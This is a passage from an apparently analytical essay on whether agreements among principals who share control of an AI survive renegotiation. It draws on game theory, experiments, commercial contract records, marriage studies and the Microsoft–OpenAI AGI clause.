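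Bernheim and Ray proposed a compromise that always has a solution. Roughly, the players may keep a set of plans even when another set looks better to both, if a chain of further switches could lead from that other set back to the first. Farrell and Maskin comment that players might not find this reasoning convincing. According to Kivinen and Kuzmics, economists still disagree about how to strengthen the weak test, but few dispute that a credible agreement must at least pass it.

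All these definitions are for two players. Farrell and Maskin doubted that they suited larger groups, since two members of a group of three might make a separate deal. The outcome may then depend on what happens to somebody who suggests one. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* models each proposal as a move in the game and allows for rewarding a party that rejects and exposes a side deal and punishing the party that proposed it.

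### Why a Pareto optimal policy passes

Most of the failures above occur because the parties write something wasteful into the agreement to influence behaviour, and when the time comes to carry it out, they can all gain by avoiding the waste. A Pareto optimal AI policy contains no such waste, which is enough to prove that it passes.

Suppose it did not. Then there would be some history h, meaning a sequence of observations and actions, after which Alice and Bob would both prefer the AI to switch to a different policy. Let g₁ be Alice's expected gain from the switch and g₂ be Bob's, each by their own beliefs after h. They could have written the switch into the agreement at the start, with the instruction "do as before, but change course if h happens". At signing, this would have raised their expected utilities by

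P₁(h) × g₁ for Alice and P₂(h) × g₂ for Bob

where P₁(h) and P₂(h) are the probabilities they gave to h. If both probabilities are above zero, both would have gained from the extra instruction, so the original policy was not Pareto optimal after all.

The weight formula leads to the same conclusion. After every history, the AI maximises a weighted sum of what Alice and Bob can still expect. If both weights are positive, no change to the policy can help one of them without hurting the other, because such a change would raise a sum that is already as large as possible. In Critch's terms, the policy leaves no further bet that it could settle and that both players would want to make.

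In the cake example with equal opening weights, Alice's weight after "red" is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. Bob can therefore gain only at Alice's expense, so she refuses to renegotiate.

This policy is efficient after every history the principals thought possible, which is more than Farrell and Maskin's strong test requires and is impossible in many of the games they studied. But Farrell and Maskin also required each player to be willing to carry out the plan, and Critch's model doesn't address whether the principals would be. The agreement could pass every test of renegotiation even if Bob had nothing to lose by repudiating it, so a drafter has to check Bob's exit payoff separately.

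### Changes that everyone would accept

The proof has gaps, and they matter because they show where an agreement ought to allow for amendment.

It covers only changes that the AI could carry out. After "red", giving Bob half the cake would lose Alice 10 and gain him 20. If Bob can do her a favour that is worth 15 to her and leaves him 15 worse off, they can trade it for half the cake. Alice then ends up with 35 instead of 30, and Bob with 5 instead of 0. Real principals usually have other business with each other, so some losers will have something to offer. Such a trade doesn't harm the original bet, since the winner still comes out ahead.

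It also assumes that each principal gave the history a nonzero probability. If Bob was certain that the cake would not be red, his weight after "red" is zero and the AI maximises Alice's utility alone. No change can then make both of them strictly better off, but some options may be equally good for Alice and not for Bob. Suppose there is also a biscuit that Alice doesn't want. The AI has no reason to prefer giving it to Bob over throwing it away. If it chooses to throw it away, Bob could ask for a change, and Alice would have no objection. The parties can prevent this with a clause that breaks ties in favour of anyone whose weight has reached zero.

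An event that nobody thought possible is a more serious problem. If the cake turns out to be blue, and both Alice and Bob had ruled that out, every policy for that case looks equally good judged by their beliefs when they signed. Critch and Russell note that the AI's choice then "can be anything". The AI might destroy the cake, which neither of them wants. Renegotiating in this case would fix an omission in the agreement, and a rule against it would only do harm.

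Principals may also change their minds without any new observation. In the interview with Filan, Critch said that people alter their beliefs "merely by thinking", and called the failure to handle this a major shortcoming of the theory. The AI keeps using the beliefs that the principals had at signing, updated on what it has observed. Suppose Alice and Bob keep talking after they sign and, before the robot has seen the cake, both conclude that red and green are equally likely. Their bet is now worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 to each, while an even split is worth 20, so both want to cancel the bet.

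Cancelling is harmless at this stage. Once the robot has reported a colour, it is too late to cancel, because the winner will no longer agree. A drafter might therefore arrange for the principals to review their beliefs shortly before any observation likely to shift a lot of priority. The principals should be careful if only one of them changes its mind, since that party may have seen something the others have not.

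Hidden effort causes a different problem, which Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed in 1990. Suppose Alice promises Bob a whole cake if the robot passes an inspection and nothing if it fails. Preparing carefully takes effort, which Bob counts as a loss of 5, but it raises the chance of passing from 50% to 80%. He values cake as before, and his value rises evenly between half a cake and a whole one. He prepares, because he expects 0.8 × 30 − 5 = 19 if he does and 0.5 × 30 = 15 if he doesn't.

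Once Bob has done the work, making his reward depend on the inspection serves no purpose. Before the inspection, Alice could offer him three quarters of a cake whatever the result. That is worth 25 to him, while an 80% chance of a whole cake is worth 0.8 × 30 = 24. She would give up 0.75 cakes instead of an average of 0.8, so if she cares only about the average, both prefer the offer. But Alice can't see whether Bob has done the work. If he expects the offer, he will skip the work and be better off by 5, and if she suspects this, she won't make the offer. Fudenberg and Tirole found that the worker will then do the work only with some probability.

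Critch's proof doesn't cover this case because its principals do no work after signing. In practice, principals may have to supply data, maintain equipment or test the AI for faults. If the agreement rewards this work according to its results, those terms need protection from renegotiation at least until the results are known.

### Committees that drop their own plans

Time inconsistency can undo an agreement that nobody has amended or broken. The economist Robert Strotz described it in individuals in 1955. Someone who discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future may sincerely plan to start saving next year, then make the same plan again a year later. According to Strotz, the person can either remove the later choice or choose now only among plans they will follow.

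Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government can have this problem even if its aims never change. In one of their examples, the best outcome is for nobody to build houses on a flood plain and for the government to build no flood defences there. But if people do build, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them. They know this, so they build, and the government pays for defences it had hoped to avoid. Announcing beforehand that it will not pay makes no difference, because people expect it to do what it will want to do once the houses are built.

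Groups have a further source of trouble, which is that their members differ in patience. Take a committee of two that gives both members equal weight. One of them values a payoff at 50% of its worth if it comes a year later, and the other values it at 90%. The committee has to choose between 10 for each member in one year and 14 for each in two years. The averages are

10 × (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 7.0 and 14 × (0.5² + 0.9²)/2 = 7.42

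so it decides to wait for the 14. A year later it takes up the question again. Now the choice is between 10 at once and 14 × 0.7 = 9.8, and the committee takes the 10. Neither member has learned anything or changed in any way.

Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that if a committee's members discount the future at different constant rates, every way of evaluating options afresh will be time-inconsistent unless it lets one member decide everything or sometimes overrules a unanimous group.

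An AI that follows the original plan avoids the reversal because it does not go back to equal weights. After a year, the plan counts the impatient member's payoffs at 0.5 and the patient member's at 0.9, which gives the impatient member about 36% of the weight. Waiting for the 14 is then worth about 10.6, so the AI waits. The impatient member would rather have the 10 and has in effect lost priority, just as Bob did after "red". The patient member will not agree to a change, so the plan survives renegotiation. It fails only if the committee can average again, as the two gentlemen in Dietrich's duel example did.

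One can also treat the committee at each date as a separate party and ask which plans all the later committees would agree to replace. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) applies this test to a planner who decides how much an economy should invest. Many investment policies are stable in that no planner would depart from them alone, but some of these lead to too little capital. The test rules those out because all planners from some distant date onwards would agree to move to slightly more capital. The equivalent for a control agreement would be a plan that the present committee and every future one had reason to keep.

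### What it costs to bargain afresh

Suppose Alice and Bob sign their bet but agree to meet and decide what to do once the robot has seen the cake. Their decision depends on what happens if they fail to agree. John Nash's theory of bargaining predicts that they will choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over this fallback. If neither gets any cake without an agreement, an even split gives 20 × 20 = 400 and giving everything to Alice gives 30 × 0 = 0, so they split the cake evenly whatever its colour.

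| If the meeting fails | Fallback after "red" (Alice, Bob) | Predicted result | Expected by each at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original bet applies | 30, 0 | Alice gets the whole cake | 27 |
| Nobody gets any cake | 0, 0 | Even split | 20 |
| A coin decides who gets it all | 15, 15 | Even split | 20 |

A meeting therefore leaves the bet intact if the original terms stay in force until everyone agrees to change them, but undoes it if the terms lapse or the AI stands idle while the principals argue. A drafter who wants to preserve the bet should check any clause that suspends the agreement during a dispute. If the parties think there is a probability q that a meeting will end in an even split regardless of colour, each expects 27 − 7q at signing, so even an occasional reopening lowers the agreement's expected value.

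If the terms actually lapse each time, the committee's habits matter. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) studies two players who divide a surplus in every period. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit publicly to a demand. If their demands are incompatible, they destroy that period's surplus. If both stay flexible, they use the status quo.

When the status quo changes for reasons outside the players' control, neither player will ever commit to demanding less than everything. In the cake example, their combined payoff then never exceeds 30, although an even split would give them 40. But if the last successful division becomes the next status quo, a player who gives way sets a precedent. Pei proves that patient players can then settle on equal shares in almost all periods, provided that committing lowers their payoffs only slightly, and that they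 would have almost nothing to gain from renegotiating. This helps principals who want to share evenly, but not those who have made a bet, because a committee used to equal shares will not let one principal take everything when the evidence favours that principal.

Expecting to bargain again also affects what the principals do before the AI acts. Suppose building the robot requires effort worth 22 from each of them. If they believe the bet will last, each expects to gain 27 − 22 = 5 by taking part. If they believe they will end up splitting the cake, each expects 20 − 22 = −2, so neither will take part and the robot won't be built.

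The loss can be larger when one party has to invest first. Suppose Bob could install better sensors at a cost of 6 to himself, and they would bring benefits worth 10, a net gain of 4 for him and Alice together. Bob can't take the sensors back once they are part of the robot. If the committee then divides the benefits equally, he gets 5 and is 1 worse off than if he had done nothing, so he doesn't install them. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It arises when someone has to bargain over the returns on an investment after making it, and the investment is worth much less elsewhere. A lasting agreement that promised Bob, say, 7 of the 10 would solve the problem and leave Alice with 3 more than she had.

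Principals may hold back information for the same reason. Doval and Skreta explain that people have less reason to report truthfully to someone who cannot promise not to use the report against them later. An AI needs to know what each principal wants and how strongly. If the committee resets the terms every year using what the AI has learned, a company that admits it would accept less may soon receive less. The company will then deliberately instruct the AI badly, and the AI will serve it worse than it could have, and perhaps everyone else too.

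What a principal contributes determines how much it can lose from renegotiation. A state that supplies computer chips can threaten to withdraw them and use them elsewhere if the committee turns against it. A state that shares its training methods, or lends its best researchers to teach the others, cannot take that knowledge back, so it has the most to lose and the best reason to withhold its contribution until it has terms that will last.

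## Judging whether losers will keep their word: experiments and contract records

The reasoning so far assumes that a losing principal leaves whenever leaving is better for them than staying. People and firms are less predictable. Some keep a promise after it turns out badly for them, and others reopen terms they chose freely. The simulated principals of Desai and colleagues could do neither, so a drafter has to rely on evidence from lotteries, commercial contracts and marriages. Much of it concerns insurance, where the lucky party wants to leave, and less concerns bets like the one Bob lost over the cake.

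### Bystanders who reopen a fair lottery

A loser who cannot undo an agreement may appeal to somebody who can, such as an arbitrator or the board of the organisation that runs the AI. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) studied people in roughly the position of that arbitrator or board. At a university laboratory in San Diego, 702 subjects helped to decide which of two poor Kenyan families would receive a $10 donation. A lottery with 20 tickets determined the recipient. A computer had already allocated ten tickets, usually unevenly, and the subject divided the other ten. If the computer had given eight tickets to family A and two to family B, subjects usually gave two to A and eight to B, so that each family had an even chance.

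The experimenters then drew the winning ticket and told the subject only which batch it came from. If it was one of the subject's ten, they unexpectedly let the subject divide those ten again. Subjects who had never faced such a decision changed 68.3% of their allocations, mostly to five tickets each. Across all the main groups, subjects most often (in 44.3% of cases) evened out the families' chances before the draw and then split the ten tickets equally after it. They evened out the chances and then left them alone in only 17.2% of cases.

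The second decision defeats the purpose of the first, which was to give A a 50% chance overall. The winning ticket is equally likely to come from the computer's batch, of which A holds 80%, or from the subject's batch, which the subject will now split equally. A's overall chance is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%.

Subjects did not think they were going back on anything. Many justified both decisions by saying that the families should have equal chances, and one explained the change as "Same as before". Practice made little difference, as subjects who had already divided tickets after a draw in earlier rounds still revised between 53% and 70% of their allocations.

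A further 72 subjects could give up the chance to revise. They did so 40.6% of the time, insisted on keeping it 30.2% of the time, and were indifferent the rest of the time. The share of allocations they revised fell from 65.3% to 36.8%. This seems to favour binding agreements, but the subjects keenest to bind themselves had the least need to. Commitment was about three times as popular as flexibility when subjects had first split their own tickets equally, but only slightly more popular when they had first evened out the overall chances. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude, though not necessarily that of a majority, is to treat equally deserving parties equally at the moment of deciding, and to see no breach in applying that rule twice.

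None of these subjects stood to win or lose anything, so the experiment does not show how Bob would behave, but it is better evidence of how the people he might appeal to would judge his case. A control agreement might allow a board to "treat the principals fairly" in a dispute. After the robot has reported "red", an even split of the cake will look fair to many board members, including some who approved the bet. The economist Mark Machina described a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of two children gets a treat. The loser asks her to toss again, since she obviously prefers tossing to choosing, and she answers that he has had his chance. Drafters who want the bet to last should instruct the board to take into account, as she did, the chance the loser had before the result was known.

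The analogy is limited because the families were indistinguishable by design, whereas Alice can say that she predicted the colour and Bob did not. Unlike professional arbitrators, the subjects also had no precedents to follow and no reputation for consistency to protect.

### Winners who have to pay

An insurance deal is tested when the lucky party has to hand something over. In *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment*, Charness and Genicot (2008) put students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in anonymous pairs. In each round both students received a regular income, and one, chosen at random, received 200 units more. Each could then give the other any amount, or nothing. They could not talk, sign anything or appeal to anyone. The experimenters paid for only one round, chosen at random at the end, so that participants could not rely on good and bad rounds averaging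 out. In that round the extra 200 units were worth nearly $12.

After every round, the pair had a fixed chance of continuing. The chance was 80% in some sessions, which means four more rounds on average, and 90% in others, which means nine. When the regular incomes were equal, a gift of 100 would have left both members with the same amount. Actual gifts were smaller, but they depended heavily on the chance of meeting again.

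| Chance that the pair continues | Average gift by the lucky member | Lucky members who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 23.7 | 34.8% |
| 90% | 49.5 | 23.9% |

Participants who became lucky also gave more if their partner's first gift had been more generous. Gifts shrank over the course of a match when the chance of another round was 80%, but held steady when it was 90%. Charness and Genicot point out that kindness alone could explain some of the giving, but giving out of kindness would not obviously double when the expected number of future rounds doubles.

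Gifts were smaller when partners had unequal incomes. In half of the matches, the regular incomes were 20 and 120 instead of 70 each. In the 90% sessions, the poorer members of these pairs gave 32 on average when lucky, compared with about 55 from members of equal pairs. Theory predicts that inequality should usually increase gifts, because the poorer member needs the insurance more and has more to fear from losing it. Charness and Genicot suggest that unequal pairs find it harder to settle on an obvious amount, and that people feel less attached to a partner whose position differs from their own. A small state that shares an AI with a large one might have both problems.

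For a control agreement, the chance of continuing is the chance that the principals will still need each other next year. That chance could be high for two hospitals that share a scheduling system, but low for two states that expect one of them to be able to do without the other once the AI reaches a certain ability. In that case, the prospect of future dealings gives the states little reason to keep their word. Every round of the experiment had the same stakes, so it cannot show what happens when a single round matters more than all the later ones together.

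### Shame in Zimbabwe

Abigail Barr studied a similar question in 23 Zimbabwean villages, where the players knew each other and so had reputations to lose, unlike students who never learn their partners' names. *Risk Pooling, Commitment, and Information* (Barr, 2003) reports that 678 villagers took part. Each chose one of six gambles, ranging from safe to risky, and then guessed which of a researcher's hands held a blue counter. A right guess earned the gamble's higher prize. The sums mattered to the players, since a day of casual work paid about 200 Zimbabwean dollars and was hard to find.

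On the first day everybody played alone. Before the second day, people in most villages could form groups that would share all their winnings equally. The rule about leaving a group varied by village.

| Rule after the gamble | Players who joined a group | Winners who left their group |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may leave | 69% | none could |
| Anyone may leave in secret | 64 of 157 (41%) | 7 of 32 |
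| Anyone may leave by raising a hand at the village meeting | 66 of 183 (36%) | 1 of 34 |

Most winners kept their word even when nobody would have known if they hadn't. They defected even less often when others would find out, and the difference is statistically significant, though it rests on eight people. These figures probably overstate how often people keep their word, because villagers chose their own groups and presumably avoided neighbours they distrusted.

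Surprisingly, publicity did not encourage people to join. Groups were smallest where exit was public, with no more than five members, while a group of twelve formed where nobody could leave. One of Barr's explanations is that people stayed out because they feared they would give in to temptation and be shamed. Another is that they feared quarrelling with a neighbour who cheated them. Barr and Genicot (2008), in *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information*, add that punishing defectors also hurts those who do it, which may make people prefer not to know about defections.

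To check whether the game reflected real life, Barr also compared the groups in it with the networks in which villagers already helped each other. The two overlapped significantly in four out of five villages where she could make the comparison.

A clause that makes every withdrawal public may therefore keep parties from leaving a control agreement but also discourage some from signing it. Companies with many other partners resemble the villagers because they will deal with the same people for years. A government whose own voters would applaud it for leaving is different, since it might benefit from withdrawing publicly. In all three villages' versions of the game, the unlucky players gained by staying, so none of them had Bob's reason to leave.

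### Staying, but doing less

A principal can also stay in an agreement but perform badly. In an experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder published in 2011, buyers and sellers traded a product whose cost was uncertain when they signed. A buyer could offer a fixed price, or a range from which the buyer would choose a price after learning the cost. The seller then chose whether to deliver normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller slightly more to produce, so a seller who cared only about money would never have chosen it.

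When costs turned out low, sellers delivered low quality in about a quarter of flexible contracts and about 6% of fixed ones. Sellers with a flexible contract could hope for a price near the top of the range and resent getting one near the bottom, while those with a fixed price had nothing to resent, even when it was lower. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder proposed that people compare what they receive with what the contract led them to expect, and that sellers saw the terms as legitimate because they had competed for them at an auction.

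The winner-takes-all clause in the cake example is fixed, because it leaves Alice no discretion after "red". A clause that gave Bob "an appropriate share" would invite the same reaction as the flexible contracts. The experiment involved strangers and modest sums, but it probably understates one danger, because its buyers saw the quality they received. A company that supplies slightly worse data to a shared AI, or tests it a little less thoroughly, may never be found out. Bilateral deals between states also lack the competition that seemed to make a low price acceptable.

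### Coffee sellers after a price jump

Contract records show what firms do with real money at stake. *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market* (2019), by Blouin and Macchiavello, uses the files of a lender that had made 967 loans to 272 coffee mills in 24 countries. Before each harvest, a mill signed contracts to deliver coffee to foreign buyers, and the lender advanced money against those contracts. The mill then bought coffee cherries from farmers, processed them and delivered the coffee, and the buyer repaid the lender.

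Some contracts fixed the price at signing. Others promised the market price at delivery, plus or minus an agreed amount. If the market price rises sharply, a mill with a fixed price regrets its promise and could earn more by selling to someone else, while a mill with an indexed price has no such temptation. Blouin and Macchiavello express the choice as a comparison. A mill with a fixed price delivers as long as

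V > (market price − contract price) × quantity

where V is the present value of staying on good terms with the buyer and the lender.

To separate bad luck from price surprises, they divided the market price at delivery by the price that futures markets had predicted at signing. A price 10% above the prediction raised the default rate on fixed-price contracts by about three percentage points but had no detectable effect on indexed contracts. They had only the lender's records, so they inferred default on the coffee contracts from loans still unpaid 90 days after the due date. Other signs of default, such as repayment by a buyer not named in the contract, showed the same pattern.

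Higher coffee prices could also have raised the mills' costs and left them unable to deliver. Blouin and Macchiavello therefore looked at deliveries due after the harvest, when the mills had already paid the farmers and a higher price could only help them. On fixed-price contracts, the default rate was about 0.5% for deliveries due in the week before a sudden price rise and about 12% for those due in the week after. Only 70 contracts fell within those two weeks, but wider windows gave similar results.

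They estimate that between 42% and 59% of defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic, meaning the mill could have delivered but chose not to. Mills defaulted on 14.5% of fixed-price contracts when the price was higher than predicted and on 6.8% when it wasn't. The upper estimate is the difference between those rates, 7.7 points, as a share of the overall default rate of 13%.

Most mills delivered, even though buyers and loan officers agreed that these contracts were nearly impossible to enforce against a mill in court. A mill that defaulted stood to lose future business, and Blouin and Macchiavello put the median value of the relationship at 44% of the value of the contract. By the formula above, a mill in that position would deliver until the market price was about 44% higher than the contract price. This roughly fits the records, where much of the rise in defaults came at price surprises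 of 50% to 80%.

The lender was less likely to lend again to a mill that had defaulted, especially if the default followed a price jump. But nearly all the defaulting mills were still in business years later. Buyers often preferred to agree when a mill asked for a better price, and one said of such requests, "the majority of the time we accept it". So the records show both repudiation and renegotiation under the threat of it.

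Buyers did not default when prices fell, even though their contracts then required them to pay more than the market price. They had usually hedged on the futures market, so defaulting would have exposed them to a loss elsewhere. They were also in countries with effective courts, where the lender could sue them. Two companies sharing control of an AI under the same reliable legal system are more like these buyers, while two states are more like the mills.

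Mills that never broke a promise were also harmed. Where the relationship was worth little, the parties expected a default and so chose an indexed price, which left the mill exposed to price swings it wanted to insure against. Other mills got smaller loans than they could have used. Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that only 26% of mills avoided both problems, and that the average mill would have produced about 16% more if contracts had been perfectly enforceable.

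The comparison with Bob is discouraging. When coffee prices jumped, the mill's future business with the buyer was still worth as much as before, so this value, V, still gave the mill a reason to keep its contract. Bob's weight in the AI's decisions falls just when he is tempted to leave, so he has a similar reason to stay only to the extent that he and Alice have other business together, such as trade or a military alliance.

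### Reopened concessions and cancelled trades

Infrastructure contracts show how often parties reopen terms when neither can easily walk away. José Luis Guasch, an economist at the World Bank, counted renegotiations in more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean awarded between the mid-1980s and 2000. Under a concession, a private company runs a public service such as a water system or a toll road, often for decades. The parties renegotiated about 30% of these concessions, including about 55% of those in transport and 74% of those in water. The first renegotiation came on average about two years after the award.

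The companies asked for most of these changes. Many had won their contracts by promising low charges, then asked to raise them or to postpone investments. A government that refused risked interrupting the water supply and the embarrassment of a failed privatisation. Guasch found that parties reopened about 17% of concessions where a regulator already existed and about 61% where none did, though countries with regulators may have differed in other ways.

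Concession contracts are the closest commercial parallel to a shared AI on which the principals have come to depend. Once an AI runs a power grid, the party that operates it can ask for better terms with little fear of dismissal. Bad luck may not explain every early renegotiation in the contract records. Some bidders may have promised too much because they expected to renegotiate, and a principal might accept unfavourable weights for the same reason. Concessions differ from a shared AI in that one party, the government, can also change the law.

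In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange cancelled trades in nickel, so traders who were losing a bet on its price did not have to break their word. Many traders, including the Chinese producer Tsingshan, had bet that the price would fall. Early on 8 March it more than doubled within hours and passed $100,000 a tonne. These traders would have had to hand over almost $20 billion in additional security, and the exchange feared that several of its members would fail. It suspended the market and cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion.

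The hedge fund Elliott Associates and the trading firm Jane Street, which had sold nickel at the high prices, sued for more than $470 million in lost profits. The High Court in London ruled against them in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in October 2024. The judges held that the exchange's rules, which every participant had accepted, allowed it to cancel trades in such circumstances. In 2025 the financial regulator fined the exchange £9.2 million for weaknesses in how it handled the price rise before the suspension, but the trades remained cancelled.

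Functioning courts thus upheld the exchange's cancellation of the trades instead of enforcing them. The outcome depended on a power in the rulebook that traders may have thought little about when they joined. A control agreement is likely to contain a similar power, such as a right for the company that hosts the AI to suspend or reverse its actions in an emergency. If one principal's loss is large enough to endanger the whole arrangement, the host will be under pressure to use that right for the loser's benefit. A host that serves only two principals has less to restrain it than the exchange, which cancelled the trades even though it had thousands of other contracts and a reputation to consider.

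### Couples whose bargaining weights move

Marriage comes closer to a control agreement in one respect, because economists describe a couple as maximising a weighted sum of the spouses' utilities. Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, asked whether those weights stay where they were at the wedding. They distinguish three regimes:

- With full commitment, the couple fix the weights when they marry and never change them, whatever happens to either spouse's wages.
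- With no commitment, they bargain afresh every year, and the weights depend only on present circumstances.
- With limited commitment, they keep last year's weights unless one spouse would now be better off leaving. That spouse's weight then rises just enough to make staying worthwhile, and the new weights persist.

Nobody can observe a spouse's bargaining weight directly, but a spouse whose weight increases should get more of what both want, including free time. The researchers therefore looked at how working hours responded to unexpected changes in wages. They allowed for the ordinary reasons wages affect hours, such as changes in the household's total income. The remaining response should follow a different pattern in each regime. The table gives the predicted effect on one spouse's hours this year.

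| Regime | Partner's wage rose unexpectedly this year | Own wage rose unexpectedly last year | Partner's wage rose unexpectedly last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| No commitment | Longer hours | No effect | No effect |
| Limited commitment | Longer hours | Shorter hours | Longer hours |

Last year's wages therefore distinguish the third regime from the other two. If past wage news still affects how much each partner works, the couple must be carrying forward an earlier change in weights.

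The data came from household surveys in 15 European countries between 2005 and 2019 and covered 39,804 couples in which both partners worked. Chiappori and colleagues rejected both full commitment and no commitment in 11 countries, though in some only at the lenient 10% level. They could reject neither in the other four (Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia and the United Kingdom). They could not reject limited commitment in any country at the usual 5% level, although the result for Greece was fairly close to that threshold.

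The contrast between the regimes is clearest in Austria. Under either full commitment or no commitment, results as unfavourable to that regime as Austria's would occur in fewer than 0.1% of samples. Under limited commitment, the figure is 69%. In the United Kingdom, all three figures lie between 38% and 50%, so the British data fit every regime about equally well.

The effects were small. In most countries, a 10% wage rise changed the following year's hours by at most 1% through the shift in weights, though the effect was up to three times as large in Italy and Luxembourg. A sharper test, which also checks the direction of the effect in the first column, no longer rejects no commitment in Hungary or the Czech Republic. The sample included only couples who had stayed in the survey for at least three years, so the results describe partnerships that lasted at least that long.

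If spouses had different beliefs, the same pattern could arise without any threat to leave, but the model rules this out by giving them the same expectations. Suppose a husband thought he had an 80% chance of promotion and his wife thought it was 50%. If they had agreed on a Pareto optimal plan and kept to it completely, his promotion would multiply the ratio of his weight to hers by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the shift would last. The couple would be settling a bet under full commitment, but in the survey the shift would look like a concession to a husband who could now leave more easily. If spouses tend to be more optimistic about their own careers than their partners are, some of the evidence for limited commitment may come from couples honouring such bets.

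The law generally cannot hold spouses or states to a promise never to leave. Spouses' agreements change and often survive, which suggests that a partnership can continue after the parties lose the power to enforce its original terms. But spouses deal with each other every day, usually know each other's circumstances well, and can foresee roughly what a divorce court would award. A state that leaves a shared AI project might try to take the system with it, and neither side may know in advance whether it could.

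Principals who share an AI could run a better test than the couples' surveys allow. If they write down the probabilities they held at signing and the AI records its observations, they can use the odds formula to predict how their weights should change. They can then compare the predicted weights with those the AI uses after each committee meeting. If the AI repeatedly gives more weight than predicted to whoever has just found a better alternative, that would mean the principals are making concessions to keep someone from leaving, even if they all agreed to every change.

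## Agreements over AI systems that were reopened

Companies and governments have already reopened agreements over AI systems, and three of these cases left a public record. In all three, people interpreted the contracts and lawyers argued about them; no AI carried out the terms the way the robot does with the cake. The sample is also biased, because partners who quietly keep an agreement don't make news. The three disputes therefore can't give a failure rate the way the coffee loans did, but they can show where each party's bargaining power came from.

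### Microsoft, OpenAI and the arrival of AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. According to OpenAI's description of its structure, which VentureBeat quoted in 2023, Microsoft's licences did not cover AGI, and the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained it.

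Microsoft's rights thus depended on a date that nobody knew, so the clause worked like a bet on timing. Suppose that access to the models that follow AGI is worth 100 to either company, and that Microsoft puts the chance of AGI during the contract at 10% while OpenAI puts it at 40%. If a clause transfers this access from Microsoft to OpenAI when AGI arrives, Microsoft expects to lose 10 and OpenAI expects to gain 40. If OpenAI offers something worth 25 in return, each expects to gain 15 overall.

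These figures are invented, and the companies may not have disagreed in 2019. OpenAI's stated mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity, so it had a reason to want the clause whatever it expected. By mid-2025 the two companies did seem to disagree. Landymore reported in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* that Microsoft no longer believed OpenAI could achieve AGI.

If Microsoft was right about that, it had little to fear from AGI itself, but it could still lose its rights if OpenAI declared AGI anyway. Alice and Bob could both see the colour of the cake, whereas in this bet OpenAI would announce the result. Fortune (2025) describes that power as a possible way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and adds that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

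OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to make the test for AGI more concrete. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement between them. It said OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. This definition has little to do with intelligence, but it protected Microsoft, which would lose its access to OpenAI's technology only once OpenAI could afford to pay it in full.

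In November 2023, the board that was to judge the matter dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from a later lawsuit, reports that Microsoft spent one weekend preparing a subsidiary that could hire Altman and his colleagues, at an estimated cost to Microsoft of roughly $25 billion. Its executives then told Altman which candidates for a new board they would not accept. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on. An agreement that names a body to decide when a principal's rights lapse is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies who can replace that body's members.

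In 2025 Microsoft's main leverage came from a different part of the 2019 terms, under which investors who had contributed most of OpenAI's capital had to approve any change to its structure. Microsoft had contributed 85% at the time of the original deal. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more ordinary company, and a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on its doing so by the end of the year. Microsoft could block the conversion by withholding its consent. In response, OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI, and Landymore reports that it was also considering an antitrust suit.

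Microsoft and OpenAI also disagreed about how much OpenAI was worth. GeekWire found that Microsoft's bank had estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bank had estimated $353 billion. The companies settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which new investment then diluted to about 27%.

OpenAI (2025) published the main terms of the new agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. More importantly, reaching AGI would no longer end Microsoft's access to new models. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and OpenAI could develop some products jointly with other companies.

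On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they amended their agreement again. The announcements of the amendment by OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) list the same terms, and neither mentions AGI.

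| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Microsoft's licence to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No terms announced |
| Where OpenAI may sell access to its models for developers | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |
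| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft out of revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The payments now run "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) inferred from this phrase that the AGI clause was dead. They are surely right about the payments, but neither company announced the end of the clause. The announcements don't cover the research methods, so one right that depends on AGI may survive until 2030.

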